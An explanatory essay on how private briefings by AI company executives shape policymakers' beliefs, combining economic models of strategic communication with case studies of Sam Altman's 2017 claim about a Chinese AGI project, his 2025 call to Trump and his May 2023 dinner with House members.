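# Private briefings by AI company executives as a source of policymakers' beliefs about AI

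## How a private briefing can form an official's belief

A private briefing is a meeting, meal, call or demonstration, closed to press and public, in which a company tells officials about artificial intelligence (AI). Heads of AI companies have privately briefed politicians and civil servants in the United States, Britain and the European Union since at least 2017. In May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, briefed members of the US House of Representatives over dinner. Most of these executives lead frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

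Officials' beliefs about AI affect which laws they write, how much they spend and how urgently they act. The executives who brief them know the technology better than almost anyone, but their companies gain or lose by what the officials conclude. Officials therefore have good reason to listen, but also to be skeptical. How skeptical to be depends mostly on what the official can check and what the executive wants.

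### How a briefing differs from public channels

Companies also reach officials through channels that leave a public record, such as public hearings, where witnesses speak in front of rivals, critics and reporters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, links to the Judiciary Committee's recordings, so readers can check the analysis against what the witnesses said.

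Written submissions leave an even fuller record. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comment and consider what it receives, and most agencies post the comments on an open website. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI and extracted the evidence each one cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study gives little support to the idea that public comments alone let companies dominate what regulators know, but it does not cover anything companies told the same agencies in closed meetings.

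In a formal safety report, a developer describes the tests it ran on a model and the results. The developer still decides what to include, but the wording stays fixed, and outsiders can compare it with how the model later behaves.

| Channel | Who hears the claim | What record remains | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Anyone | Recording, often a transcript | Other witnesses, press, researchers |
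| Written submission | Anyone who opens the file | Full text | Other commenters, the agency |
| Formal safety report | Anyone, if the company publishes it | Full text | Researchers, rivals, evaluators |
| Private briefing | The people in the room | Memories, private notes, sometimes a diary entry | The people in the room |

In a private briefing, a company can discuss an unreleased model or a security flaw that it could not safely describe in public, and a minister can ask a basic question without embarrassment. But nobody outside the room can correct an error, and anyone who later studies the meeting has to rely on what participants choose to recall.

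### Why officials depend on companies

Frontier developers hold facts that nobody else has. While a developer trains and tests a model before release, only its staff and the people it invites can use the model. The test results stay private unless the company chooses to share them or the law requires it to.

Governments have few technical staff who could fill the gap. Tran and colleagues describe regulators as relying heavily on expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law article that opposes most AI-specific legislation, argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed and fast-changing information that good technology rules would need. Academics can supply some of it, but they also depend on the industry. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) points out that critical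 research is hard to do without the industry's involvement because it controls data, computing power, expertise and funding.

An independent evaluator can test a company's models and give officials a second assessment of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this kind of testing. But an evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

None of this makes it improper to consult companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats some industry participation in policy as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. But it is hard for officials to judge how far to believe a company that knows the subject well and has a stake in what they conclude.

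### Claims that nobody can check

In economics, cheap talk is a claim that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. A forecast that AI will match human experts within three years is cheap talk at the time of the meeting, even if the speaker believes it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of communication between two sides whose interests may differ. A sender knows a number and sends a message about it, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The model is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Crawford and Sobel proved that if the two sides' interests differ, the sender in equilibrium reveals only a range that the number falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver gains more from the exchange when the two sides' preferences are closer.

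For example, suppose the number is how powerful a new technology will be, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants to match public spending to it, and the company wants spending 0.1 higher than that. Each side loses more the further spending is from its own target. If the official believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to every figure it gave, and an official who knew this would stop believing them. The official can still believe two vague messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and responds to each with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that knows the true value is exactly 0.3 wants spending of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so it gains nothing by misleading the official. If the company wanted spending 0.25 higher or more, the official would learn nothing even from vague messages.

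Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that full honesty can be an equilibrium when both sides want the same thing, and that talk is worthless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most AI briefings fall somewhere between. A company and a defence ministry may both want to stay ahead of a foreign rival but disagree about who should pay for it or what rules the company should obey. An official may therefore have good reason to believe an executive on one subject and be very sceptical of the same executive on another.

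One problem with applying Crawford and Sobel's model to AI is that the receiver in the model knows which way the sender is biased, while an official may not. A company that wants contracts or investment gains if officials think its models are very powerful. When those officials are drafting rules, the same company may prefer them to think the risks are manageable. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed attributed a range of aims to industry, from keeping the burden of regulation low to winning legal certainty.

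### Claims that officials can check, and the facts left out

Some of what companies show officials can be checked, such as a test result with its data attached. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom studied what happens when an interested party can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. His examples included a salesman facing a buyer and a regulated firm facing a regulator.

His result is surprisingly favourable to the listener. An official who assumes the worst about anything missing gets full disclosure. Suppose each company has scored its model's safety from 1 to 5 and can either show the official the certificate or withhold it. A company with a 5 shows it. The official then takes silence to mean a score between 1 and 4, which averages 2.5, so companies with a 4 or a 3 show theirs too. That leaves only 1 and 2, so a company with a 2 also shows its certificate, and the official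 can conclude that any company still silent has a 1.

The argument depends on the official noticing that something is missing. Milgrom writes that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An official in a briefing usually cannot, because they do not know how many tests the company ran or whether it measured what matters. The company can therefore practise selective disclosure, saying only true things while leaving out those that would change the official's view. In *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, Rappoport (2025) shows that the more evidence a listener expects the speaker to hold, the more sceptically they should treat an incomplete account. An official should therefore be more sceptical of a gap in a briefing from a frontier developer with a large testing team than of the same gap in one from a start-up.

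Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. An hour-long meeting puts a similarly tight limit on how many facts a minister can take in.

Inviting several companies may not solve the problem. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between interested parties generally does not bring out all the relevant facts for a listener who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. AI companies compete for customers, but they share an interest in convincing officials that AI is important.

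*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places these two bodies of theory on a continuum, where lying carries no penalty at one end and no one lies at the other. Real briefings fall in between, because an executive who tells a minister something false risks losing access later. That risk is greater for a claim about last month's test than for a forecast about the next decade.

### Briefing as help to allies

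Research on the US Congress has long shown that lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that legislators care about many issues but lack the time, staff and information to work on them all, whereas lobbyists specialise in a few. In this account, lobbyists choose legislators who share their group's objective and give them analysis, draft text and political intelligence, so that those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do.

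Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because, to use it, the legislator has to put some of the office's own effort into the issue, which leaves less for other work. A briefing can therefore change what an office spends its time on without changing anyone's opinion. Deception is also less of a worry, because the lobbyist and the legislator want the same outcome and a reputation for lying can end a congressional lobbyist's career.

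Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists can persuade a legislator who has only a weak preference, when a public vote will probably decide the matter and the result of that vote is in doubt. These three conditions seldom occur together, and AI meets them only in part. A politician who has never thought about AI has no settled objective for anyone to assist, and Hall and Deardorff accept that legislators who have invested little in an issue may be easier to influence. But many briefings take place long before any vote. The theory is also about legislators, and it applies less well to a prime minister or a regulator.

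### What the discount does to a belief: a worked example

This example uses invented figures and the ordinary rule for updating a probability to show the effect of a speaker's interest.

An official who hears a company claim that its next model will be able to do some important task might have given this a 20% chance before the meeting. The company would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and, because the claim helps the company, 60% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such situations, the claim is true in 200 and false in 800. The company makes it in 180 of the true cases and 480 of the false ones. The claim is therefore true in 180 of the 660 cases in which the official hears it, or about 27%, so the briefing should raise the official's estimate by about seven percentage points.

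A second official also starts at 20% but forgets that the company has an interest, and assumes it would make a false claim only 10% of the time. This official expects to hear 180 true claims and 80 false ones, and so ends up about 69% confident. Both officials heard the same words, and the 42-point difference in their confidence comes entirely from how often they assume the company would make a false claim.

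An independent test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, would confirm 162 true claims and 48 false ones out of the 660 that the careful official hears. About 77% of the confirmed claims would then be true.

| What the official has to go on | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| Company's claim, discounted for interest | 27% |
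| Company's claim, with its interest ignored | 69% |
| Discounted claim, and the test confirms it | 77% |
| Discounted claim, and the test contradicts it | 4% |
| Claim with interest ignored, and the test contradicts it | 20% |

The official who ignored the company's interest reached 69% by giving its claim as much weight as the independent test, which alone would also have raised the official's belief from 20% to 69%. The mistake still affects that official's belief after better evidence arrives. When the test contradicts the claim, the careful official drops to 4%, while the other only returns to 20%.

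If a second company makes the same claim, and the credulous official treats that company as an independent and disinterested source, the official's belief rises to about 95%. This makes the error worse, because two companies with the same reason to make a claim provide much less evidence than two such sources would.

In practice, nobody can look up the 60% figure. An official can estimate it only from the speaker's past record and what the company stands to gain, and reasonable people will differ about both. The official at 69% reasoned badly, but the claim may still turn out to be true.

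### What a demonstration proves

Milgrom mentions a product demonstration as one way to make a salesman's information verifiable. An official who watches an AI system succeed once in a live demonstration sees that it can do the task, but learns little about how often it would succeed.

Suppose one model completes a task in 30% of attempts and another completes it in 95%. If an official watches a single honest live run, a success is about three times as likely from the second model. Seeing one success is therefore evidence that a model is reliable, but it is far from conclusive.

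A demonstration is even weaker evidence when the company chooses what to show. If a model succeeds at a task only once in twenty attempts, a company that makes fifty attempts has about a 92% chance of getting at least one success to show. Staff can also rehearse many tasks and bring the one that works best. To learn how often the system succeeds, the official would need to know who picked the task, how many attempts the company made beforehand and what the failures looked like. The same caution applies to demonstrations of danger. If a model breaks into one computer in front of a minister, the minister learns that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work against a well-defended target.

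### Capture and crowding out

Critics worry that private briefings can contribute to regulatory capture, as well as give an individual official a mistaken belief. In regulatory capture, money, information or a shared outlook leads policy to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulations that govern them and that those regulations work mainly to their advantage.

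Private briefings mainly involve two routes of industry influence, information and shared outlook. Wei and colleagues call the first information capture, in which companies shape what policymakers know and which issues they consider. The second, cultural capture, works through common backgrounds, personal networks and the speakers' status. In their 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15, information management in 9 and status in 7. Most interviewees still did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

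Capture is harder to prove than to suspect. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that proof requires three things: an account of the public interest that others can dispute, a shift of policy away from it and toward the industry, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They think observers diagnose capture far too readily. One of their examples is a private letter from 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new federal railway commission because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

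Evidence about AI has the same weakness. Birhane and colleagues list private meetings with regulators among the industry's tactics. They counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their count also misses any meeting that reporters never learned about.

People who see capture as a danger disagree about the remedy. Dickinson treats the danger as a reason to pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies. Carpenter and Moss respond to such arguments that capture comes in degrees, and that a partly captured rule may still serve the public better than no rule.

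Crowding out is a more specific charge, that company accounts displace independent ones that officials would otherwise have heard or built up. A minister who meets ten executives and one academic has heard mostly from companies, but if the minister would have met only one academic anyway, the executives displaced nobody. Crowding out would occur if, for instance, the minister cancelled other meetings or decided against hiring technical staff because the companies seemed to have the subject covered. Under Hall and Deardorff's matching grant, it could also occur because staff who work up a company's idea have less time for anyone else's. An alarming briefing may instead lead an official to seek independent advice.

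### Evidence that a briefing changed a belief

A record of a meeting does not show that it changed anyone's mind. Five questions help to determine whether a briefing formed an official's belief or only preceded it.

1. What did officials believe before and after? If companies mostly brief their allies, as Hall and Deardorff would expect, an official who agrees with the company afterwards may have agreed all along. Only an earlier statement can show a change.
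2. Do the officials' words match the speaker's? An unusual phrase, date or comparison that reappears in a speech is a useful trace. It counts for less if the executive had already used it in public, where the official could have met it without any briefing.
3. Who else told them? Officials also hear from scientists, civil servants, intelligence agencies and the press, and several of these may have carried the same message in the same month.
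4. Could anyone outside the company check the claim at the time? A test result with data, a demonstration and a ten-year forecast deserve very different discounts.
5. Did the claim prove right? A correct forecast counts in the speaker's favour the next time, even if the officials who accepted it had no good grounds for doing so.

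## Sam Altman's private claims about China and human-level AI, 2017 and 2025

In the summer of 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace with China. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Altman reportedly told him that the technology industry would achieve AGI during his new term.

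Both claims gave a government a reason to back OpenAI. Intelligence agencies could investigate whether China had such a project, but nobody in January 2025 could check when AGI would arrive.

### The claim about a Chinese project

The account of the 2017 meetings comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long investigation of Altman, published in the New Yorker in April 2026. Their main subject was whether people close to Altman trusted him, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported. The blogger thezvi quotes their passage on the meetings in *OpenAI #16*. When officials pressed Altman for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings. After one meeting, he promised to send proof to an official but never did.

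At least one official looked into the claim. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, attributes the check to a single official, while Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that intelligence officials found no evidence of such a project. Both quote one official as saying, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Landymore takes this to mean that Altman made the whole thing up, but the quote doesn't establish that, because Altman could have used a rumour to raise money and still believed it.

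Altman told the New Yorker that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way." He disputed the wording but did not deny saying something similar. thezvi considers the claim false however Altman phrased it. He also found the article mostly fair, but thought it leaned towards making things look suspicious.

If a secret project is supposed to be enormous, a search that finds nothing should make an official much less confident that it exists, though it cannot prove that it doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official leaves the meeting thinking the claim has a 10% chance of being true. The official also thinks the agencies would have an 80% chance of finding traces of the project if it existed, and would find none if it did not. If they find nothing, the chance that the claim is true falls to about 2%.

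### What China had announced, and what OpenAI needed

China did publish a national AI plan that summer. It aimed to match the United States in AI research facilities by 2020 and to lead the world by 2030, with uses in farming, manufacturing, domestic security and surveillance. On 21 July 2017 Elon Musk, a co-founder and funder of OpenAI, forwarded a New York Times article about the plan to two colleagues, in an exchange that OpenAI (2024) released during its legal fight with him. The plan was a public industrial policy for AI in general. Officials could not have read in a newspaper about the crash programme to build AGI that Altman claimed, and he produced no evidence for it. The published accounts date the first meeting only to the summer, so he may have exaggerated the news or spoken before it came out.

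Even in recent years, outside analysts have questioned whether China is racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the narrative of an escalating race misleading and argues that China puts long-term development goals first. An analysis of Chinese strategy in 2025 cannot rule out a secret project in 2017, but this one is consistent with what the officials found.

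OpenAI, then a non-profit with 55 staff, did need money. On 12 July 2017 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware." In the near term, Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's stock of graphics chips from 600 to 5,000, which he estimated would cost no more than $12 million up front and $5–6 million to run over the next year. The billions that Altman asked for therefore correspond to OpenAI's long-range estimate of what AGI would cost.

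Altman does not appear on the 21 July thread, but it shows how his colleagues were connecting China, money and government. Musk wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and offered this as another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and eventually a "government project", with question marks for the date. Musk was worried that China would take OpenAI's work, whereas Altman reportedly told the officials that China had a giant project of its own and that OpenAI needed public money to keep up with it.

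Altman was already comparing AI to the atomic bomb project in May 2015, when he asked Musk whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to a message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He saw Google as the competitor. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that Altman's analogies presented China as the enemy in a national security setting and Google in a corporate one. Kanchwala adds that Altman stressed the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to audiences worried about safety. An intelligence official who heard only the version about China could not have known that Altman described different threats to different audiences.

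Farrow and Marantz also describe a "countries plan" that OpenAI executives discussed in 2017, under which world powers might bid against each other for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's fear of the other pushes both into a choice they would rather avoid. Every nation would need to fund OpenAI, because not doing so would seem dangerous. A story about a Chinese AGI project would put the same pressure on American officials. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that OpenAI calls this description of the discussions "ridiculous" and maintains that staff only informally discussed high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. The New Yorker reviewed documents from the time about the countries plan, so the evidence for it is firmer than for what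 Altman told the officials.

The government did not pay OpenAI the billions in any of these accounts. The officials behaved much like the sceptical listener in Milgrom's model of disclosure. They asked for the evidence, and when they received none, at least one of them looked for it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later recommended that the United States set up its own "Manhattan Project for AGI." The commission could have picked up the phrase from Altman's briefings or from other sources. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes years of discussion in Silicon Valley, followed by a manifesto from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that brought the idea into the mainstream in June 2024.

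### The call to Trump

In a 25-minute call, Altman told President-elect Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, according to three people familiar with the call whom The Japan Times (2025) cited that February. He added that OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres across the country, so as to reach AGI before Chinese competitors. The announcement of the data centre venture, called Stargate, came at the very start of Trump's term. By then Musk had his own competing AI company. He had a prime place on the dais at the inauguration while Altman sat in an overflow room, and The Japan Times describes the announcement as a way for Altman to outflank him.

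Trump's staff could have checked part of what Altman told him by asking to see the contracts. A company that commits billions of dollars also has more to lose than one that only makes claims. Forecasting AGI carried little risk by comparison, and the investment is only weak evidence for the forecast, because data centres can earn money from AI well short of human level.

Trump's enthusiasm for the project does not show that he believed the forecast, because a president who likes big deals would welcome $100 billion of construction whatever he thought about AGI. The reports of the call do not describe Trump's views on AGI before or after it, so they cannot establish that Altman changed them.

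Trump's incoming vice president, JD Vance, also distrusted the companies' motives. A month before the call, Fortune (2024) reported that Vance had questioned whether firms such as OpenAI and Meta called for regulation because it would benefit them. He feared that rules would block new entrants and entrench the leading firms. Altman countered that OpenAI had itself been "the little up-and-comer very recently." But this dispute was about regulation, and a politician can suspect a company of wanting protection from competitors while accepting its predictions about the technology.

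Altman's advice to governments changed with the administration, and officials in each heard him recommend something close to what they already favoured. In the interview with WNYC Studios, Marantz recalled Biden administration national security officials telling him and Farrow that Altman had visited the White House often and urged it to regulate AI more heavily. Under Trump, Altman helped launch a building programme for an administration that treated safety as a false concern. He says he has had to adapt to changing circumstances, an explanation Farrow thought was "not totally unfair".

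### What Altman told the public that month

On 20 January, the day of the inauguration, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and was not going to deploy it the following month. He asked people to "chill and cut your expectations 100x" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"*, 2025). Rumours that OpenAI had reached AGI had been spreading, partly because fans read hints into employees' teasers, according to Fortune (2025). The day before Altman's post, an OpenAI researcher had complained about "vague AI hype" on social media.

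Someone could sincerely make the statements in both the post and the call, although they sound contradictory, if they thought the chance of AGI was near zero within a month and well above half within four years. Altman had also made the longer forecast publicly. He told Bloomberg Businessweek, in an interview published in early January, that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. Trump therefore heard roughly what any reader of that interview could have learned, although perhaps without the "probably". Second-hand recollections of the call cannot show whether Altman left the word out or his listeners forgot it.

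The two messages still moved expectations in opposite directions, and each suited OpenAI. Fans who expected AGI in February were bound to be disappointed by the company's next product, so it helped to lower their hopes. Altman was seeking Trump's support for a vast building programme, which looked more urgent when hopes for AI were high.

Axios reported that month that Altman had also scheduled a closed briefing for US officials in Washington on 30 January. The report came out before the briefing, so it cannot show what he told them, and the call remains the better evidence of his private forecasts.

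### Judging a forecast that nobody can check

Trump's advisers could not yet have checked Altman's prediction, but they could have asked him what he meant by AGI. The Japan Times describes it as the moment when technology matches human intelligence. Fortune defines it as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task that a human can. A system that does most office work better than most people might meet a loose reading of the first definition but not the second. Without an agreed definition, Altman and a critic could disagree in 2029 about whether the same system had proved him right.

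The advisers could also have asked how OpenAI's earlier forecasts had turned out. In the email of July 2017, Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and AIs should consistently win programming competitions. He also thought AGI might be possible in roughly six to eight years, between 2023 and 2025. Robotics was far from solved in 2020, and Altman confirmed in a January 2025 post that OpenAI had not built AGI. Some of the other predictions came true, but years late. An official who knew this record would have had reason to take OpenAI's predictions about what AI would achieve seriously, but to add several years to its dates.

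The 2017 emails are also some evidence that Altman was sincere. OpenAI's leaders were predicting rapid progress to one another long before the call to Trump, so Altman did not invent short timelines for that call. The evidence is imperfect because Musk was among the recipients and the company wanted his money.

Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the forecast could still prove right, and AI has advanced very quickly since Altman made it.

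### How much rests on anonymous recollection

The story about China depends heavily on unnamed officials describing meetings that took place nearly nine years before publication. Farrow and Marantz told WNYC Studios that they spoke to more than 100 people and interviewed Altman more than a dozen times, but those numbers cover their whole investigation. Only a few people can have attended the meetings with intelligence officials, and none of the accounts mentions a recording or a note made at the time.

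Farrow said that Altman's rivals had been pushing personal allegations against him, and that months of reporting found nothing to support them. This is a reason for caution about hostile anonymous sources, but also a sign that the two reporters did not print everything they heard.

Altman's failure to deny the claim outright lends it a little support. His testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, does little to confirm or refute it. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and admitted to lying occasionally, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had lied to government bodies, and the judge reminded the jury that lawyers' questions are not evidence.

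The sources for the 2025 call are also anonymous, and people "familiar with" a call may not have been on it. But they spoke within weeks, the data-centre announcement supports part of their account, and Altman had made much the same forecast in public, so it would matter little if they got some of his phrasing wrong. The exact words matter far more for 2017. If Altman spoke only of a large Chinese push into AI, and the officials now misremember this as an "AGI Manhattan Project", then he told them something close to the truth.

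## Altman's dinner with House members, May 2023

On Monday 15 May 2023, about 60 members of the US House of Representatives had dinner at the Capitol with Sam Altman, watched him use ChatGPT and questioned him for at least two hours. No reporters attended, but several members described the dinner as they left. Their accounts were immediate, unlike the later recollections of Altman's 2017 meetings with intelligence officials. Altman testified under oath on the same subjects the next morning, so readers can compare the members' accounts with his public testimony.

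### Altman's campaign in Washington

The dinner was part of a campaign that began within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January, Altman spoke to members of Congress at an off-the-record breakfast arranged by the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation. He answered questions and previewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March. That month he also met Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In early May he joined the heads of Microsoft, Google and Anthropic at the White House to meet Vice President Kamala Harris. They also met President Joe Biden briefly, CNN (2023) reported. On the same trip, Altman discussed regulation and China's AI development with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

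The morning after the House dinner, Altman testified for about three hours before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Later that day he briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks and spoke at an event that the House Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, attended. He ended the evening at a steakhouse, where Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had gathered more than a dozen other senators. By 7 June, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, or nearly one in five.

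Altman asked for many of these meetings, but members also sought him out. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, told CNBC (2023) that she had invited him to address the caucus. McCarthy and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, then insisted on opening the event to the whole House.

Altman also had help from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The New York Times that he and Altman commented on each other's draft memos and blog posts, and that their companies coordinated their messages before the White House meeting. An official who heard the two companies agree at that meeting should therefore have counted them as little more than one source.

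### What the demonstration could show

Altman used ChatGPT on a big screen. He asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, who was hosting the dinner with Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican. He then asked for a speech Johnson could give to introduce the bill. Lieu called the result "a beautiful speech." Johnson told CNBC that it "kind of also freaked us out."

House members give and hear such speeches all the time, so they were well qualified to judge the draft. The product was also publicly available, so any member who doubted the demonstration could repeat it. Lieu had little to learn from it because he had already introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that called on Congress to regulate AI.

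Writing a bill and speech to name a post office is about as easy a task as Congress could give a chatbot. Both follow a standard form and contain few facts, and a factual error would do little harm. ChatGPT's best-known weakness was that it made things up as fluently as it stated facts, and this task gave it little opportunity to do so.

The next morning, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, described a harder test. Her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, telling voters where to go instead. It sent them to "1234 Elm Street", which Klobuchar called completely fake, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Other senators had better results. Mazie Hirono's staff had it write a speech in her style about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and she thought the speech was really good. The senators'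 tests were more informative than the post-office bill because people with no stake in the product chose the tasks, and because one senator reported a failure.

Members could not learn from any of this how capable AI would become, what it would do to employment or which rules it needed. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, worried that a good show would affect their judgement anyway. In Fung (2023), *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, she objected that the head of a company facing regulation had been able to present "a magic show to the regulators" just before a hearing on how to regulate it. But the audience was House members and the hearing was in the Senate, so her objection applies better to the senators who had met Altman privately before they questioned him.

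### What members said on leaving

About half a dozen members spoke to CNBC outside the dinner, and everyone it quoted was positive or neutral. Lieu called it "fantastic" and said it was hard to hold members' attention for close to two hours. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat in her third term, said she had "never been to a meeting like this." Eshoo found Altman "forthcoming" and told Axios (2023) that there was nothing menacing about him. The other fifty or so guests may have been less impressed, since people who enjoy an event are probably more willing to praise it to reporters.

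Some members also described what they had learned about policy. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, understood Altman to say that AI could not go forward without some legislation, but that it would be harmful "to shut down the momentum." Jay Obernolte, another California Republican, has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. He had talked with Altman about controlling what goes into advanced AI, much as governments control the raw materials for nuclear weapons, and he suggested an international registry of organisations with enough computing power to build it. At the hearing, Altman said that the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence would be a threshold of computing power, though he preferred one based on what a model could do. The two men's ideas were similar, but the registry, at least, seems to have been Obernolte's own suggestion.

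Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, said Altman had described AI as "a tool, not a creature", which Khanna took to mean that it would assist people and not replace them. According to Khanna, Altman also said that AI would do tasks, not jobs, and so would help people with their work without displacing them. Khanna told CNN that Altman's most helpful contribution was "ramping down the hype."

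Khanna therefore left reassured by the same dinner that "freaked out" Johnson. NBC News' *House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* quotes Johnson before the dinner on the "unprecedented threat" that AI presented to humanity. Khanna had previously talked with Altman about whether OpenAI should make its models open. Both men may have taken from the evening what fitted the views they already held, but only Johnson's reaction can be compared with a statement he made beforehand.

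### Tasks, jobs and a one-day working week

Khanna's version of the second point was more comforting than what Altman said in public the next day, and much more comforting than what he had told Lieu two months earlier.

| Occasion | Who heard it | What Altman said about work |
|---|---|---|
| March, OpenAI's offices | Lieu | AI could have a devastating effect on labour and cut the working week from five days to one |
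| 15 May, the dinner | About 60 House members | AI will do tasks, not jobs, and will not displace the jobs people have (as Khanna reported it) |
| 16 May, the hearing | Senators and the public | GPT-4 is good at tasks, not jobs, but will "entirely automate away some jobs" and create better ones |

These statements are easier to reconcile if they refer to different systems. At the hearing, Altman was talking about GPT-4 and similar models, and he accepted that "the landscape will change" with very powerful systems. His remark to Lieu was presumably about those later systems. Khanna's account contains a promise about AI in general rather than a description of one model from 2023, and it omits the jobs that GPT-4 would eliminate. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether Altman left out these qualifications at dinner or Khanna left them out afterwards.

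Many people could also lose their jobs even if AI replaces only tasks. Suppose AI takes over four-fifths of the tasks in every job and the amount of work stays the same. No job has disappeared completely, but employers need only a fifth of the hours. They could give everyone a one-day week, as in Altman's remark to Lieu, or keep one worker in five and dismiss the rest. A member who heard that AI does "tasks, not jobs" would have needed to ask how many tasks, and what would happen to the people who used to do them.

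The senators had more help with such questions because other witnesses testified alongside Altman. When Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, asked about employment, Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of AI hype, said this wave of technology would differ from earlier ones. He thought AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, pointed out that IBM, whose privacy chief was also testifying, had said it might cut 7,800 positions because of AI.

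### A tool that might escape

"A tool, not a creature" is a metaphor, so no test could have shown it to be right or wrong. Altman repeated it at the hearing and to reporters afterwards. According to Fox News (2023), he said people are tempted to treat AI as if it were human, which he thought was the wrong way to think about it. This was fair advice about a chatbot that writes in the first person.

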